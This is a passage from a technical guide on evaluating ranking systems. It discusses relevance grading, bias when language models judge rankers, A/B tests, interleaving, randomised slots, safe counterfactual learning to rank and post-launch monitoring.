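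The relevance grades should be new because old ones mostly cover results that older rankers found. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested rerankers on grades from a 2021 research competition. Assessors had graded 97 per cent of the top-ten results from RankLLaMA-7B, but only 76 per cent of those from Rank1-7B, a newer reranker that reasons before answering. Rank1-7B scored lower, and the researchers think the missing grades are a likely reason.

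The operator should report the average grade beside NDCG, because a list of poor items can still have an NDCG of 1. A falling average shows that the results got worse, but not whether the ranker or the available items caused the drop. Neither measure covers things users care about but graders can't see in the text, such as whether a seller delivers on time.

### Query types and variety

An average score can hide losses on some queries. If NDCG rises by 0.01 on common queries, which make up 80 per cent of searches, and falls by 0.04 on the rest, the average doesn't change. Reporting results separately for common and rare queries, and for each product category, reveals such losses. The operator should choose the groups in advance, because with 20 groups and the usual 5 per cent threshold, on average one will look significant by chance.

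An operator can run the old and new rankers on the same queries and count how many different items each ranks first. This requires no labels, and it would have revealed the exposure collapse described earlier, in which accuracy hardly changed. But a lower count doesn't prove harm, since the old ranker may have ranked many different poor items first.

### When a language model does the grading

Many operators have a language model grade results to save money. This is risky if the same model also supplied the training labels, because the ranker has learned to reproduce that model's grades, including its mistakes. In the extreme case, a reranker grades its own list by marking every item above some score as relevant. Because it sorted the list by the same score, all the "relevant" items come first and NDCG is 1, its maximum, even if people would judge those items irrelevant.

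Meng and colleagues had eight rerankers judge one another and found that each tended to favour itself and its own family. RankLLaMA-7B ranked itself first and the 13-billion-parameter version second, while the larger model ranked them the other way round. That error is small, since the two were within 0.01 of each other in average precision when graded by humans. Judges from two older families made a larger error by sometimes scoring Rank1 little better than BM25, although Rank1-7B scored 0.402 and BM25 0.248 on the 2019 data when graded by humans.

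The judge and the ranker don't have to be the same model. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had Google's Gemini models grade several rankings of the same passages, including one sorted by human grades. The table gives NDCG@10 on queries from 2019.

| Ranking | Human grades | Grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Reranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
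| Reranked by RankT5, a different language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Gemini scored both language-model rankers above the order that people considered best. Balog and colleagues interpret this as bias. Part of the gap may have another cause, because an order sorted by one judge's grades will nearly always lose points under another's, and human grades with only four levels leave many ties. Either way, an operator with only Gemini's grades would choose the wrong ranking by human standards. The researchers found no sign that Gemini's grades favoured text rewritten by a language model.

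A high correlation between human and automatic rankings of many systems is only weak evidence that a higher score means better results. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) cites an analysis by Clarke and Dietz in which Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orderings, was 0.89 for 75 systems but only 0.51 for the top 20. If there are no ties, the two rankings ordered about 5 per cent of all pairs differently, but about 25 per cent of pairs among the top 20. The second figure is more relevant to an operator choosing between two good rankers. Clarke and Dietz also entered a 2024 competition with a system that, according to *Judging the Judges* (2025), followed the same method as the automatic grading. The system came 5th by automatic grades and 28th by human ones.

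Adding a second model as a judge helps somewhat. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models from three providers judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had voted. Agreement between each model's ranking of nine chatbots and the human ranking ranged from τ = 0.17 to 0.89. When two cheap judges from different providers reached the same conclusion, it was right more often than a single judge's, but only because requiring agreement filtered out one poor judge. The models also tended to disagree with people on the same answers, so two judges are not two independent checks. Judges may perform differently on search results.

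Martinez recommends using different model families to write and to judge, hiding which version is which, and checking the judge against a human sample from every kind of case. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) uses two measures for such a check: the share of items that the model grades higher than people do, and the average difference between the model's grades and people's. If people grade four items 1, 2, 0 and 3, and the model grades them 2, 2, 1 and 3, the share is 50 per cent and the average difference is +0.5. The operator should calculate both measures separately for each ranker, because inflating both rankers' scores equally distorts the comparison less than inflating only one ranker's scores.

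An operator can also use human grades to train a better automatic judge. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trained a small classifier for each search topic on some of the topic's human-graded results, then used it to grade the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people, the classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.88 and prompted language models scored 0.32 to 0.58. This method needs human grades for every topic, so it suits a fixed set of test queries better than a stream of new ones.

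### A/B tests

In an A/B test, the system assigns each user at random to the old or the new ranker and compares outcomes such as purchases. The two groups are alike on average, so a difference too large for chance must come from the ranker. This is the most direct evidence about users, but it requires a large sample. If 4 per cent of users buy something, an operator needs about 430,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3 per cent relative increase. For a 1 per cent increase, the operator needs 3.8 million in each group.

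Airbnb's A/B tests are slow because customers travel only about twice a year, search for days before booking, and respond slightly to most changes. If the new ranker is worse, everyone in its group gets worse results for the whole test. An A/B test also can't show how authors will respond, because both groups search the same pages or products.

### Interleaving

Interleaving mixes the two rankers' results in one list and counts which ranker's items users choose. Suppose the old ranker's order is a, b, c, d, e and the new one's is b, c, a, f, g. In Airbnb's version, the system works as follows:

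1. It flips a coin to decide which ranker goes first in this search. Say the old one wins.
2. It takes each ranker's best remaining item. These are a and b, so the list begins a, b, with a credited to the old ranker and b to the new one.
3. Both rankers' next remaining item is c, so c goes in third place and neither gets credit.
4. The next two items are d and f, which complete the list: a, b, c, d, f.

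If the user books the new ranker's item, the new ranker wins that pair. Each ranker's item is equally likely to be placed higher, so position bias cancels out. The operator then compares the number of users who favoured each ranker.

Interleaving is sensitive because each user compares both rankers, so differences between users matter much less. At Airbnb, it needed about a fiftieth of the traffic an A/B test required. When engineers tested a ranker that moved a random listing to the top, interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of users, while the A/B test took weeks.

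Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving experiments with A/B tests of the same or nearly the same rankers. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82 per cent of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. Random error in the A/B tests may explain some of the disagreement. Airbnb uses interleaving to choose which rankers to A/B test, so the sample probably contains few rankers that failed interleaving and provides little evidence of how many good rankers fail it.

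When a new ranker gave up a little booking probability to serve another goal, the A/B test found no change in bookings, but interleaving showed a large loss. Users in the interleaving test saw listings from both rankers side by side and picked the old ranker's more attractive ones. Interleaving is therefore unsuitable for changes that affect the list as a whole, such as greater variety.

Airbnb has a third method for such cases. Each user sees one ranker's list, and the system calculates the other ranker's list without displaying it. A booking counts in favour of the displayed ranker if it ranked the item more than two places higher than the hidden ranker did, and a bigger gap counts for more. Over 30 experiments, the main measure had a 0.65 correlation with A/B test results and needed about a fifteenth of the traffic that A/B tests did. The method can mislead when one ranker makes much better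 use of a user's recent clicks, because that ranker then benefits from clicks on the other ranker's results.

### Small randomised slots

An operator can also fill one position at random in a small share of searches. Suppose a shop gets a million searches a week and, in 1 per cent of them, fills fourth place with a random item from the top 50 candidates. This gives 10,000 displays a week that don't depend on how any ranker orders the candidates, including some of items that users would otherwise never see. All of them are in the same position, so differences in clicks can't be due to position.

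If 2 per cent of the random items get a click, the shop has 200 clicks a week. For each click, it can check which ranker would have placed the clicked item higher. If the rankers are equally good, the clicks should split about evenly, and a split of at least 114 to 86 would be statistically significant. Two hundred clicks are enough to detect a clear difference between rankers, but not to judge single products, most of which get no clicks. If the usual item in fourth place gets clicks 5 per cent of the time, the shop loses about 300 clicks a week by running the test. Airbnb's experience with random listings at the top suggests using a lower position, where a poor item does less harm.

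### Limiting the departure from the old ranker

Live tests limit harm by exposing few users to a new ranker. Safe counterfactual learning to rank limits how far the new ranker can depart from the logging policy. This is most useful when clicks are few and inverse propensity weighting gives noisy estimates. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, train the ranker to maximise

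estimated clicks − √( (Z / N) × ((1 − δ) / δ) × D )

The estimated clicks per search come from inverse propensity weighting. N is the number of logged searches, Z is the number of positions a user examines on average, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. D measures how differently the two rankers spread users' attention. For each item, one squares its share of attention under the new ranker and divides by its share under the old one, and D is the sum of the results. D is 1 if the shares are identical and rises as they diverge.

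The earlier items P, R and Q have relevances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Users examine the three positions 100, 70 and 40 per cent of the time, so Z is 2.1. The table assumes that δ is 0.05 and that the estimated relevances are correct.

| Order | Estimated clicks | D | Objective, 100 searches | Objective, 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, R, Q (old) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.318 | 0.887 |
| P, Q, R | 1.04 | 1.17 | 0.357 | 0.972 |
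| Q, P, R (best) | 1.07 | 1.53 | 0.288 | 0.992 |

With 100 searches, the method swaps only the lower two items. With 10,000 searches, the penalty is a tenth as large and the method moves Q to the top.

With probability 1 − δ, a given ranker's true expected clicks are at least as high as the objective. With 10,000 searches, the best order should get at least 0.992 clicks, more than the old order's 0.95. With 100 searches, the guaranteed minimum for the chosen order is only 0.357, which doesn't rule out a large loss. Users are then protected mainly because the new order stays close to the old one. The proof covers only a ranker fixed in advance, but training picks the best of many using the same clicks, so the stated probability may be too optimistic.

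The guarantee assumes that clicks follow the position-based model, that the examination probabilities are known, and that the old ranker gave every relevant item some exposure. It protects only against a loss of clicks, so a ranker that attracts more clicks by showing worse items would also satisfy it.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on simulated clicks. The table gives NDCG@5 by human grades.

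| Data | Old ranker | Usual weighting, 400 searches | Safe method, 400 searches | Usual weighting, 1 billion | Safe method, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Web30K | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.481 | 0.480 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.706 |

In simulations, the safe method matched the old ranker after 125 to 400 searches, 89 to 97 per cent fewer than the usual weighting needed, and lost almost no performance in the long run. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes.

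*Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) extends the method to trust bias and introduces another method, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), which assumes nothing about users. PRPO stops rewarding the ranker once an item has moved a certain distance. With a limit of 15 per cent on the change in an item's DCG weight, for example, an item in sixth place gains nothing by rising above fourth. A tight enough limit can provably keep the change in ranking quality below any chosen size, but it restricts improvements as much as losses.

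In simulations where users mostly clicked on irrelevant items, the extended safe method got drastically worse as such clicks accumulated, because its penalty shrinks with more data. PRPO with fixed limits lost at most about 10 to 20 per cent, depending on the data set. In the main experiments, though, PRPO's limits widened as data accumulated, and a ranker trained that way would eventually lose this protection too. An operator who isn't sure that the click model is right should keep the limits fixed until a live test supports loosening them.

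### Monitoring after launch

Authors may start to copy whatever the new ranker rewards. To detect this, the operator can save a random sample of pages at launch and later score the saved and current versions with the same frozen ranker. If the scores rise, the pages have gained more of what the ranker rewards. People should then grade both versions. If the grades rise too, authors may have made their pages more useful, and if they don't, the ranker is probably rewarding something superficial. The sample should include low-ranked pages, because a ranker that favours long pages will fill the top places with them even if no page changes. The operator should also sample new pages, which can be written for the ranker from the start. Detectors of adversarial documents can supplement this check, but ordinary copying won't trigger them.

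Some harm to users also appears late, so the operator can keep a random 1 per cent of users on the old ranker for several months and compare returns, complaints and survey answers. Suppose the new ranker raises purchases from 100 to 103 per thousand users, but the share returned rises from 5 to 8 per cent. Customers then keep 94.8 purchases per thousand users instead of 95. Returns and complaints are rarer than clicks, so small differences take a long time to detect, and surveys miss people who don't answer. Like an A/B test, this comparison can't measure harm from changes in what authors write. Launching the new ranker in some regions or product categories first gives some evidence about that harm, if authors there are otherwise similar to authors elsewhere.

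### A worked diagnosis

In a hypothetical case, a shop's new ranker raises NDCG on logged clicks by 3 per cent, but DCG calculated from human grades stays flat and the number of different products ranked first falls by a third. Several explanations are consistent with these results, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG and DCG weight queries differently | Calculate both measures from both kinds of label | The disagreement disappears when the measures match |
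| The human sample is too small | Grade more queries | A gain or loss appears |
| The ranker copies the old display order | Compare the rankers on clicks from randomised slots | The new ranker has no advantage |
| The ranker favours popular products regardless of the query | Split the human grades by query type and product popularity | Gains on common queries offset losses on rare ones |
| Users value something graders can't see | Run an A/B test and follow returns | Customers keep more purchases |

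The shop should first recalculate the measures and split the existing grades, which requires no new data. It should also check the margin of error. If the average DCG is 10 and the difference between the rankers has a standard deviation of 3 across queries, a sample of 200 queries has a margin of about ±0.42. A true gain of 3 per cent, or 0.3, could easily look like no gain at all. With 2,000 queries, the margin is ±0.13.

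If the disagreement remains, clicks from randomised slots can distinguish copying from a real preference. Interleaving would be faster, but its users see both rankers' products, and showing how people respond to the narrower range alone requires an A/B test. If customers keep more purchases in that test, the shop has good reason to launch despite the flat human grades. It should still watch the sellers who lost first place, because they may leave or start copying the winners.
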